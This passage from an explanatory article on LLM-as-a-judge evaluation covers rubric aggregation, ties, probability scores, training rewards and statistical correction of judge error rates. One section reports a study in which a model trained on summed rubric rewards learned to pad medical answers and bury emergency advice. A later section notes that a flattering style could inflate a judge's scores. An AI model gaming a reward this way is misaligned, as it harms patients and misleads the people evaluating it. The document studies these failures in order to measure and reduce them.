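| Gemini Deep Research | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Both judges ranked Gemini Deep Research first, reversing the original order. Under Claude Sonnet 4.5, its lead over OpenAI Deep Research was statistically significant ($p = 0.003$). Under Gemini 3 Flash, the lead was about half as large and could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.219$). With the same reports, criteria and weights, a developer who used only one judge would report either a clear winner or a near tie, depending on the judge.

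Gemini 3 Flash gave all three systems higher scores than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The two judges disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, and in 452 of them Gemini 3 Flash passed a criterion that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed. No human experts settled these disagreements, so Gemini 3 Flash may have been lenient or Claude Sonnet 4.5 severe. Gemini 3 Flash raised the score of OpenAI's system by more than that of Google's, so it did not especially favor its own company's system.

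The two judges agreed most on criteria with a weight of 2, not on those with the highest weight. Cohen's kappa was 0.48 for criteria with a weight of 1, 0.57 for 2 and 0.53 for 3. For core findings in Gemini Deep Research's reports, it was only 0.31. An error on a core finding changes the score three times as much as an error on a detail, so these criteria deserve the most human checking.

### One call or separate calls

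A developer can ask for all the verdicts in one request or make a separate request for each criterion. Separate requests halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay audit, although Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference in performance. Grading a HealthBench conversation this way typically takes 10 to 20 requests.

Separate requests cost more because each one repeats the instructions and texts. Providers charge by the token, which is a small piece of text. If the instructions and texts take $T$ tokens and each of $n$ criteria takes $c$ tokens, one request contains $T + nc$ tokens, while separate requests contain $n(T + c)$ in total. For example, if the leaflet, summary and instructions take 2,000 tokens and each criterion takes 50, four criteria need 2,200 tokens in one request or 8,200 in four. Twenty criteria need 3,000 tokens in one request or 41,000 in twenty.

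Many providers charge less for text that repeats at the start of successive requests. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the 20 separate requests would cost about as much as 6,800 tokens at full price. To get the discount, the developer has to put the criterion after the shared text.

The choice of judge can affect the cost as much. The two judges in the *ResearcherBench* test gave the same number of verdicts, using separate requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $112, or 4 cents per verdict, and Gemini 3 Flash cost about $18, or 0.7 cents per verdict.

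The pharmacy could check the dose and the warning in separate requests, because a judge with a favorable impression of the writing could miss a failure in either one. If it also had several minor checks on language, it could put them in one request and compare the results with those from separate requests on a small sample.

### When criteria depend on one another

Using separate requests keeps the judge from seeing its other verdicts, but it doesn't make the criteria independent. Suppose the pharmacy has one check for "States the dose" and another for "Gives all the information needed to take the tablet." A summary that omits the dose fails both, so it is penalized twice for one fault. The double penalty may be deliberate, as with the penalty for a wrong dose, but an accidental overlap gives the dose more weight than intended.

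Criteria can also overlap by design without any sign of this to the judge. One chemistry question had separate criteria for fully explaining a relationship, worth 2 points, and partly explaining it, worth 1 point. The weights added up to about 9, but the highest mark was about 8, which suggests that the teaching assistants never awarded both. The formula would therefore give a perfect answer only $8/9$, or 0.89.

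Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the assistants on the criterion for a partial explanation in only 16% of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit where they had not. This is probably because a full explanation also contains a partial one, and the judge was given one criterion at a time, with no indication that the two were mutually exclusive. A single criterion with three levels, worth 0, 1 or 2 points, would fix both problems.

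*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem, where a text gets credit for a step whose premise has failed. For example, an answer may earn points for its use of evidence even though the facts are wrong. In the pharmacy's case, a summary might say "Take four tablets at breakfast, with a full glass of water" when the correct dose is one tablet twice a day. It would pass a check for "Explains clearly how to take the dose", even though the clear explanation would make the error more dangerous.

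Penalties can have a premise too. In an example from Lv and colleagues, an answer loses points for omitting a note about medical uncertainty. That penalty makes sense only if the answer gives clinical advice.

A developer can look for overlapping criteria in human verdicts on a varied set of texts. If two criteria almost always pass or fail together, they may measure the same thing, although good writers may simply do well on both. If the judge's verdicts on the criteria correlate much more strongly than people's do, a halo effect is a more likely cause than the wording of the rubric.

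### Required criteria and gates

A text that fails a required criterion fails overall, whatever its other verdicts. A pass mark on the total score can also make a criterion required, even if it isn't labeled that way. A text that fails only criterion $i$ scores $1 - w_i/W$, where $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion and $W$ is the sum of the positive weights. Any pass mark above that value makes criterion $i$ required.

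If a correct dose has weight 4 and the other criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1, a pass mark of 0.65 rejects every summary without a correct dose and accepts one that lacks only the warning. With equal weights, a pass mark high enough to reject a summary that lacks only the dose also rejects one that is only slightly too long. Listing the required criteria and reporting the weighted score separately is clearer, for example "Fail: no dose; score 0.60."

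A judge that is lenient on each criterion can still be severe overall if a text must pass many of them. Suppose that, on each criterion, a judge correctly passes 96% of the texts that meet it, and that its errors are independent. With two required criteria, 92% of the texts that meet both would pass. With ten, only 66% of the texts that meet them all would pass. Halo would make the errors fall more often on the same texts, so fewer good texts would fail. The pharmacy should therefore require only criteria whose failure makes a summary unusable, such as a missing dose or warning, and have a person check a sample of the failures.

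A required criterion also makes false passes more serious. A judge that overlooks the missing dose turns a fail into a pass, and the three other verdicts can't correct that error. So the judge's specificity on that check matters more than its average accuracy across the rubric.

With a gate, the verdict on one criterion determines whether another counts. For example, a pharmacy could count "Explains clearly how to take the dose" only if the dose is correct. This works well when the first verdict is reliable, but one mistaken fail removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it.

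Lv and colleagues propose a soft gate that reduces the credit instead. For a criterion with one premise, it is

$$\text{adjusted value} = p\,[\,q + (1-q)\lambda\,].$$

A criterion that depends on a premise earns a credit of $p(q + (1 - q)\lambda)$, where $p$ is the judge's estimate that the text meets the criterion, $q$ is its estimate that the premise holds, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit kept if the premise fails. $\lambda$ is set to 0.6 for a weak premise, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only if the premise holds. Suppose the judge estimates a 90% chance that an explanation is clear but only a 25% chance that the dose it gives is correct. If the correct dose is a strong premise, clarity earns $0.9 \times (0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.2) = 0.36$, compared with 0.9 in a plain sum.

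One experiment used these rules as training rewards for two small models. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average score on three benchmarks was 66.4 with a plain sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with soft gates. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. This suggests that hard gates can do harm in training when the judge's verdicts are noisy. They may still suit decisions about which texts to accept, where letting a bad text through may be worse than rejecting a good one.

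### Agreement on the result but not on the reasons

A combined result can match people's results even when the judge and the people find different faults. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested how 24 models behave under pressure in 904 scenarios, such as one where a user cites impressive credentials to defend a flawed business plan. Each scenario lists desired behaviors and failures. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, marked which of these occurred and also gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

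To check the judge, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations in the same way. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human scores. After the researchers grouped the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the judge and the people agreed on 70% of the conversations. The judge had scored most of these conversations 3 or 4, so agreement might be higher on a typical set.

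Agreement on the reasons between the judge and the majority of the raters was much lower for failures (F1 of 0.11) than for desired behaviors (0.69). If the F1 for failures pools all the conversations, for every failure that both sides marked, there were about 16 that only one side marked.

Petrova and Burden suggest that unclear definitions, different readings of the behavior or the design of the rating form may be responsible. The sample also contained few clear failures, and the human verdict was "fail" only if most raters had marked a failure, so the estimate may be unstable. Even so, a developer couldn't rely on this judge's list of failures to decide what to fix in a model.

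In the audit of research packages by Liu and colleagues, the judge found the faults but gave grades that didn't reflect them. Here the judge gave grades close to people's but cited different faults than people did. Calculating the grade from the verdicts would solve the first problem but not the second, because the calculation would still use the disputed verdicts.

Developers should compare the judge with people on each criterion as well as on the total. If the pharmacists fail a summary only for its missing dose and the judge fails it only for its language, both give it 0.75 even though they disagree on both criteria.

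## Using the scores to rank, select and train

A pass/fail verdict is enough to decide whether to publish a summary, but it can't rank the summaries that pass. If the pharmacy wants to publish the best of four summaries its model wrote for a leaflet, and three of them pass, it has to pick one of the three at random. That is harmless if any acceptable summary will do, but it loses most of the benefit of writing four.

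### Choosing the best of several texts

A judge can agree fairly well with reference scores overall and still be poor at picking the best text. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg then measured how much the judge's choices improved on random ones:

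$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}},$$

where each term is the average reference score of the chosen answers. Recovery was only 21%. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, when chance alone would give 25%.

The correlation was misleading because some prompts get better answers than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. These differences raise the correlation but don't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

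Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in about 67% of pairs. In an example from Landesberg, four answers have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, a random pick averages 0.74, which loses most of the benefit of picking the best answer.

GPT-5 could often tell tied answers apart when it compared them directly. On 7,000 pairs, asking it which answer was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The test included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, and the gains were less consistent when the judge had to choose among four answers. The number of comparisons also grows quickly if every pair is compared, from six for four texts to 45 for ten.

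### How many levels a scale really has

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of formats for selection. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) each scored 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in five formats. The answers came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers. In three of the formats, the judge graded each answer alone, either as accept or reject, from 1 to 5, or from 0 to 100. In the "anchored" format, the judge compared each answer with one fixed, fairly good answer to the same prompt. In the "tournament" format, it compared every pair of answers to a prompt.

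To measure how finely each format separated the answers, the researchers calculated the effective number of levels. If a share $p_i$ of the answers gets score $i$, two randomly drawn answers tie with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, and

$$\text{effective levels} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

A judge that gives half the answers an 80 and the other half a 90 has two effective levels, even on a 0–100 scale. The table shows the range across the three judges. The last column shows how often the judge's top choice was also GPT-4's. A random pick would match GPT-4's top choice 36% of the time.

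| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Anchored | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 14–28 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

With a single pass/fail verdict, more than three-quarters of the selections were therefore random picks among tied answers. The 0–100 scale was better but much coarser than its 101 values suggest. The judges used only 33 to 37 of them, and 75% to almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five. By a second formula, which gives more weight to rarely used scores, the scale had 9 to 12 effective levels. By either formula, it had two to three times as many effective levels as the 1–5 scale, although it offers twenty times as many scores.

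The tournament had the fewest ties but didn't make the best choices, partly because the judges favored an answer for its position in the prompt. Gondara and colleagues measured this bias by swapping the two answers. If $q$ is the judge's preference for an answer and $b$ is its preference for the first position, the verdict is $q+b$ in one order and $-q+b$ in the other, so half the sum of the two verdicts is $b$. On a scale from −2 to 2, Nemotron favored the first position by 0.89, while DeepSeek and Qwen favored the second by 0.33. In the tournament, the answer listed first was always in the first position, and when there were four answers, Nemotron picked it 67.5% of the time. Running each comparison in both orders would cancel most of this bias but would double the number of judge calls.

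### Why a common rank correlation favors coarse scores

By one popular measure, accept/reject was the best format for two of the three judges. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting the pairs they order the same way, $C$, and the pairs they order oppositely, $D$. Its two main versions treat ties differently:

$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{n_0}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}.$$

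Here $n_0$ is the number of pairs, $n_1$ is the number the judge ties, and $n_2$ is the number tied in the reference. Every tie shrinks the denominator of $\tau_b$ and so raises the result.

Suppose the correct order of three answers, from best to worst, is a, b, c, and a pass/fail judge accepts a and b but rejects c. It orders two pairs correctly (a over c, b over c) and ties one, so $\tau_a = 2/3$, or 0.67, and $\tau_b = 2/\sqrt{2 \times 3}$, or 0.82. A developer who chooses at random between the two accepted answers would pick the best one only half the time.

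DeepSeek's results followed the same pattern, with a $\tau_b$ of 0.55 for accept/reject and 0.52 for 0–100, and a $\tau_a$ of 0.22 for accept/reject and 0.38 for 0–100. Gondara and colleagues recommend $\tau_a$, a related measure called Somers' D, or the share of correct top choices. The share of correct top choices is the safest measure when the judge is used to choose one text. For example, a judge that ranks the three answers a, c, b instead of a, b, c has a $\tau_a$ of 0.33, but it always picks the best one.

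### No clear winner after training

The researchers also tested whether the format affected the models trained on the selected answers. They used DeepSeek's scores to keep the top answer for each prompt, then kept the best 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers. They trained 66 versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, including baselines such as random selection. Four other judges then compared the results on 300 new prompts.

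Selecting training answers with a judge generally beat selecting them at random. At 50%, the models trained on answers chosen with 1–5 scores won on about 5 to 11 more prompts per 100 than those trained on random answers. But no format beat another according to more than one of the four judges.

The formats may still differ in quality. Accept/reject did worse than 1–5 in all 12 comparisons and worse than 0–100 in 11 of 12, but most of these differences were too small to confirm in this experiment. The formats also led to very different selections. At 10%, two formats' selections overlapped by only 2% on average (shared answers divided by all answers in either set). Many different selections may have been good enough to train a similar model. Gondara and colleagues recommend 1–5 or 0–100 over a single pass/fail verdict.

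### Scores from probabilities

These ties came from using only the judge's printed score. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A developer who can read these probabilities can get a much finer score from the same request.

One such score is G-Eval's weighted average, also called the expected score. The judge answers with only a number. The developer rescales the judge's probabilities for the allowed scores so that they add up to 1, then averages the scores using these probabilities as weights. In the invented example below, two summaries tie at 4 when the judge prints its most likely score.

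| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |
| Summary B | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.7 |

*TrustJudge* (2025) describes this loss of information as a primary source of inconsistency when comparing scores.

Pass/fail verdicts have an equivalent. The developer asks a yes/no question and adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes", such as "Yes" and "yes", then does the same for "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula:

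$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{\text{total for yes tokens}}{\text{total for yes tokens} + \text{total for no tokens}}.$$

If the "yes" tokens have a total probability of 0.60, the "no" tokens 0.30 and all other tokens 0.10, the score is $0.60/0.90$, or 0.67. Another summary might score 0.95, although the judge would most likely print "yes" for both.

Girrbach and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary 1–10 scores on ten benchmarks where one of two answers is known to be better. The table shows how often each judge scored the better answer higher, with ties between printed scores broken at random.

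| Judge | Printed 1–10 score | Expected score | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% |

The expected score helped three judges by 4 to 6 points and also helped them rank longer lists. When the judges scored answers from 22 models to the same 1,000 prompts, Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5-mini rose from 0.30 to 0.45, and Selene-1's rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

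The method failed with the other two judges. Prometheus did not follow the new prompts. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3 14B's failure to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so a 10 starts with the same token as a 1. A calculation that uses only the first token could therefore give an excellent answer a terrible score. A scale of single digits or letters, such as the 20 letters used in *RubricRefine* (2026), avoids this problem.

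The probability of "yes" worked less well overall. It improved pairwise accuracy for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B but lowered it for Selene-1 and Llama. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they also matched 1–5 ratings less well. For Selene-1, the probabilities had an average correlation of 0.52 with such ratings, compared with 0.63 for printed scores and 0.64 for expected scores.

Some models don't provide token probabilities, which is why *RubricRefine* had to leave out o3-mini. *Auditing the Judge* describes a commercial service that returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Asking the judge to reason before scoring also reduces the benefit of using the expected score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the probabilities are often more concentrated after reasoning, so the expected score is close to the printed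 one.

Probability-based scores break ties but don't remove leniency. A judge that splits its probability between 8 and 9 for a poor text gives it an expected score of about 8.5.

### Scores as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the judge's scores as rewards. With a common method called GRPO, the model being trained writes several answers to a prompt and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The strength of the push for answer $i$ depends on

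$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards}},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover only the answers to the same prompt.

Adding two points to every score leaves $A_i$ unchanged, so uniform leniency does no harm here. Ties are a problem, because if every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

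Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether specific criteria make better rewards than a plain 1–10 score. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger model wrote each question's rubric from a reference answer.

They combined the criteria in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a pass/fail verdict on each criterion, and a program calculates the weighted share of passes. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and common mistakes to avoid 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10.

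Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative improvement over a plain 1–10 score was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It also used a 1–10 scale, so the result supports giving the judge specific criteria but doesn't show that pass/fail rewards are better than numerical ones.

In a smaller experiment on the source of this gain, the model trained with plain 1–10 scores got 23.9% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The result rose to 31.7% when the judge was given a reference answer, 32.0% when it was given criteria written without one, and 35.9% when the criteria were based on one. Stating the expected content and listing it as criteria both seem to help, although part of the gain may be specific to GPT-4o-mini, which was the judge in both training and testing.

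### Collecting easy points and missing the vital one

HealthBench scores can rise while the answers get worse for patients. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each conversation, the same kind of score that training rewarded. Appropriateness was the score on a separate set of criteria from physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

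Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model's answers were four times as long. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" was about 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

When the reward is a sum of scores on separate criteria, a model can make up for missed criteria by meeting easy ones, and training reinforces this. A reminder to drink water can add as many points as a correct decision about whether someone needs emergency care, and it is far easier to include. Before any training, the researchers tested for this incentive by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the average reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it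 by only 0.9 points.

They then trained the model with other ways of combining the criteria. One, ProRubric, rewrites the criteria as two to five broader requirements. An answer gets credit for a requirement only if it meets every part and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
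| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups, where all must pass | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One 1–10 score based on the original criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a single requirement | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Larger weights and shorter answers made little difference, but every method that didn't add up separate criteria helped. A single 1–10 score did about as well as ProRubric, consistent with the advantage Gunjal and colleagues found for implicit aggregation. Combining everything into one pass/fail requirement caused ties, and in about two-thirds of the groups, every answer received the same reward.

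None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its original level. ProRubric still adds up its requirements, so extra material can earn points. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

The appropriateness scores came from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro rather than clinicians. Its macro F1 against physicians was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 for physicians compared with one another. Two judges given no criteria also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a clear preference.

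### Equal weights with unequal effects

Counting passed criteria also produces ties. Using the judge's probabilities avoids most of them but creates another problem, which Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call reward gain imbalance. They score each criterion by the log odds of "yes":

$$D = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

A criterion's gain is its average score for texts that meet it minus its average score for texts that don't. Criteria with larger gains have more influence on the total, even if the developer weights all criteria equally.

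Suppose the pharmacy's judge scores doses with high confidence, at +7 or −7, and two language checks with low confidence, at +1 or −1. A summary with a wrong dose that passes both language checks gets $-7+1+1=-5$. One with the correct dose that fails both gets $7-1-1=5$ and ranks higher, although it meets fewer criteria. The pharmacy might like that result, but it reflects the judge's confidence rather than the importance of the dose. If the judge's confidence on the language checks were high enough, the summary with the wrong dose would rank higher.

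Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, and this made most rankings worse. With Mistral 7B as the judge, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on the PointRubric dataset. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random errors in that criterion's scores.

Their own method limits extreme scores instead. For each prompt, it splits the scores into a low and a high cluster and finds the median of each. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median, and lowers any score above the higher median to that one. If the medians were −2 and 3, a score of 7 would become 3. The table compares four methods on PointRubric, where the correct order depends on how many criteria each answer meets.

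| Method | Mistral 7B: whole order right | Mistral 7B: best answer chosen | Qwen3.6 27B: whole order right | Qwen3.6 27B: best answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of passes | 31% | 68% | 63% | 95% |
| Log odds | 75% | 87% | 85% | 96% |
| Probability of "yes" | 75% | 90% | 85% | 97% |
| Limited log odds | 77% | 90% | 85% | 97% |

Ties make counting passes much worse for ranking all the answers. But when choosing only the best answer, the stronger judge lost just about 2 points by counting passes. A developer with a good judge and several criteria can therefore often select well using only pass/fail verdicts.

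Limiting the scores made more difference in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on writing tasks, with Qwen3.6 27B as the judge. Mistral's score on WritingBench, where each answer gets between 10 and 100 points, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with log odds, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with limited log odds. They did not train a model with pass counts, so the experiment doesn't show how much ties would have hindered training.

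### The argument for keeping three grades

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, gives another reason not to reduce rewards to pass/fail: some changes in a judge's scores during training never affect the verdicts. Cole assumes that the judge has an unreported score for each criterion and passes a text if that score is above a fixed cut point $\tau$. A stretch changes every score $S$ to

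$$S' = \tau + d(S-\tau),$$

where $d$ is a positive number. Scores move toward the cut point or away from it but never cross it, so every verdict stays the same.

Suppose scores on one criterion are normally distributed with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and the cut point is 6. About 69% of the texts pass. A stretch with $d=2$ changes the mean to 8 and the standard deviation to 4, but the pass rate stays the same. Adding a "partially met" grade for scores from 4 to 6 would make the change visible, because the share of texts scoring below 4 rises from about 7% to about 16%.

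Cole proves that adding a third grade makes every such stretch visible if all the scores are normally distributed and the cut points don't move. A fourth or fifth grade reveals no further stretches. Cole therefore recommends asking whether a text meets each criterion fully, partially or not at all, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

To test this, Cole used a judge's scores on seven criteria for answers to mathematics and science problems from the benchmarks MATH and SciBench. Stretching each criterion separately gave 14 cases. The three-grade results changed in all 14, and the pass/fail results changed in none. With 1,024 answers and a stretch of 1.5, a statistical test would detect each change at least 96.5% of the time. This is a best case because the test uses the exact distribution of grades before and after the stretch.

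The assumptions held only roughly. The cut points drifted during training on both benchmarks. Cole's model also treats ordinary improvement as a change in one general quality that affects all criteria. On HealthBench, that model predicted the changes in grades less accurately than assuming that nothing had changed. Cole suggests that medical tasks may be too varied for one general quality to describe.

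The argument is about detecting changes, and Cole did not test whether three-grade rewards train better models. The stretches were artificial, and searches through real training runs found no harmful change that left the verdicts exactly the same.

Collecting more grades also cannot reveal every problem. If a model learns a flattering style that raises the judge's score on each criterion in the same proportions as real improvement would, no scale can distinguish the style from real improvement. Cole constructed an example in which two models received identical grades although their estimated accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Distinguishing them would require evidence from outside the judge, such as correct answers kept out of training.

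## Correcting and monitoring a judge

A developer who has measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true pass rate from the judge's pass rate. Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language model judges.

### The correction for pass/fail verdicts

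With $q_1$ for sensitivity, $q_0$ for specificity and $\theta$ for the true share of acceptable texts, the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate $p$ becomes

$$p = \theta(q_1+q_0-1) + (1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}.$$

Suppose the pharmacy's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and passes 78% of the summaries. The corrected rate is $(0.78+0.70-1)/(0.90+0.70-1) = 0.48/0.60$, or 80%. The judge's pass rate is close to this because its mistakes nearly cancel. Of every 100 summaries, it wrongly fails 8 and wrongly passes 6.

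Suppose the same judge grades a much worse summarizer, with a true rate of 20%. It passes 18 of the 20 acceptable summaries and 24 of the 80 unacceptable ones, for a pass rate of 42%. The correction gives $(0.42+0.70-1)/0.60$, or 20%. The judge's pass rates for the two summarizers differ by 36 points, but the true difference is 60.

### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and chance affects each of them. An approximate 95% confidence interval is the corrected rate plus or minus

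$$\frac{1.96}{q_1+q_0-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts that only the judge grades, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of texts that humans labeled unacceptable and acceptable. With 1,000 judged summaries and 100 human labels of each kind, the margin is about 9 points for the good summarizer and 13 for the bad one. Running the judge on an unlimited number of summaries would narrow the good summarizer's margin only to about 8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

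Lee and colleagues ran simulations with the same error rates, 1,000 judged texts and 200 human labels. A slightly refined version of this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

The best mix of labels depends on the summarizer. By Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb, 200 labels should include about 66 unacceptable summaries for the good summarizer and about 141 for the bad one. They suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind to roughly estimate the error rates.

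The denominator, $q_1+q_0-1$, is the $P_c$ or Youden's J from earlier. When it is close to zero, the judge passes good and bad texts at nearly the same rate, and the correction magnifies small errors in the estimates. The table uses a true rate of 80%, 1,000 judged texts and 100 human labels of each kind.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Denominator | Judge's pass rate | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
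| 95% | 90% | 0.85 | 78% | ±5 points |
| 90% | 70% | 0.60 | 78% | ±9 points |
| 96% | 25% | 0.21 | 92% | ±19 points |
| 90% | 20% | 0.10 | 88% | ±54 points |

Having too few labels of one kind can also produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For one catalog, the paper estimated the judge's error rate from only three labels of nonexistent items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

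The correction also can't recover problems that a judge never reports. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reviewing customer-service transactions reported no defects in cases where human reviewers confirmed 23. If a judge passes everything, the corrected pass rate is always 100% or more.

### Whether to use the judge at all

A developer with 200 human labels could simply report the share of texts that people passed, which is often more precise than correcting the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the correction with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and adds the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate on the labeled set. If people pass 79% of the labeled summaries and the judge passes 77%, the pharmacy adds 2 points to the judge's pass rate on the large set. A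 refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are poor predictors of people's verdicts.

The table applies their formulas to the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It assumes a true rate of 80%, 200 randomly drawn human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | ±7.8 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
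| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 points |

A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both for the correction to be better than using human labels alone. Even at 90%, the correction is better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

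The correction's main advantage is that the pharmacy can reuse its labels when the share of good summaries changes. If the pharmacy instead always added the 2 points that worked for the good summarizer, it would report 44% for the bad summarizer, whose true rate is 20%. The correction would still give 20%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

### When error rates don't carry over

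A new system may make different mistakes. If a better summarizer no longer makes obvious errors, the remaining ones may be harder for the judge to catch. Suppose the judge's specificity drops from 70% to 50% while the true pass rate stays at 80%. The judge now passes 82% of summaries, and a correction based on the old specificity estimates the true rate at 87%.

The error can be much larger when a developer compares two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Youden's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but most methods missed this.

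| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

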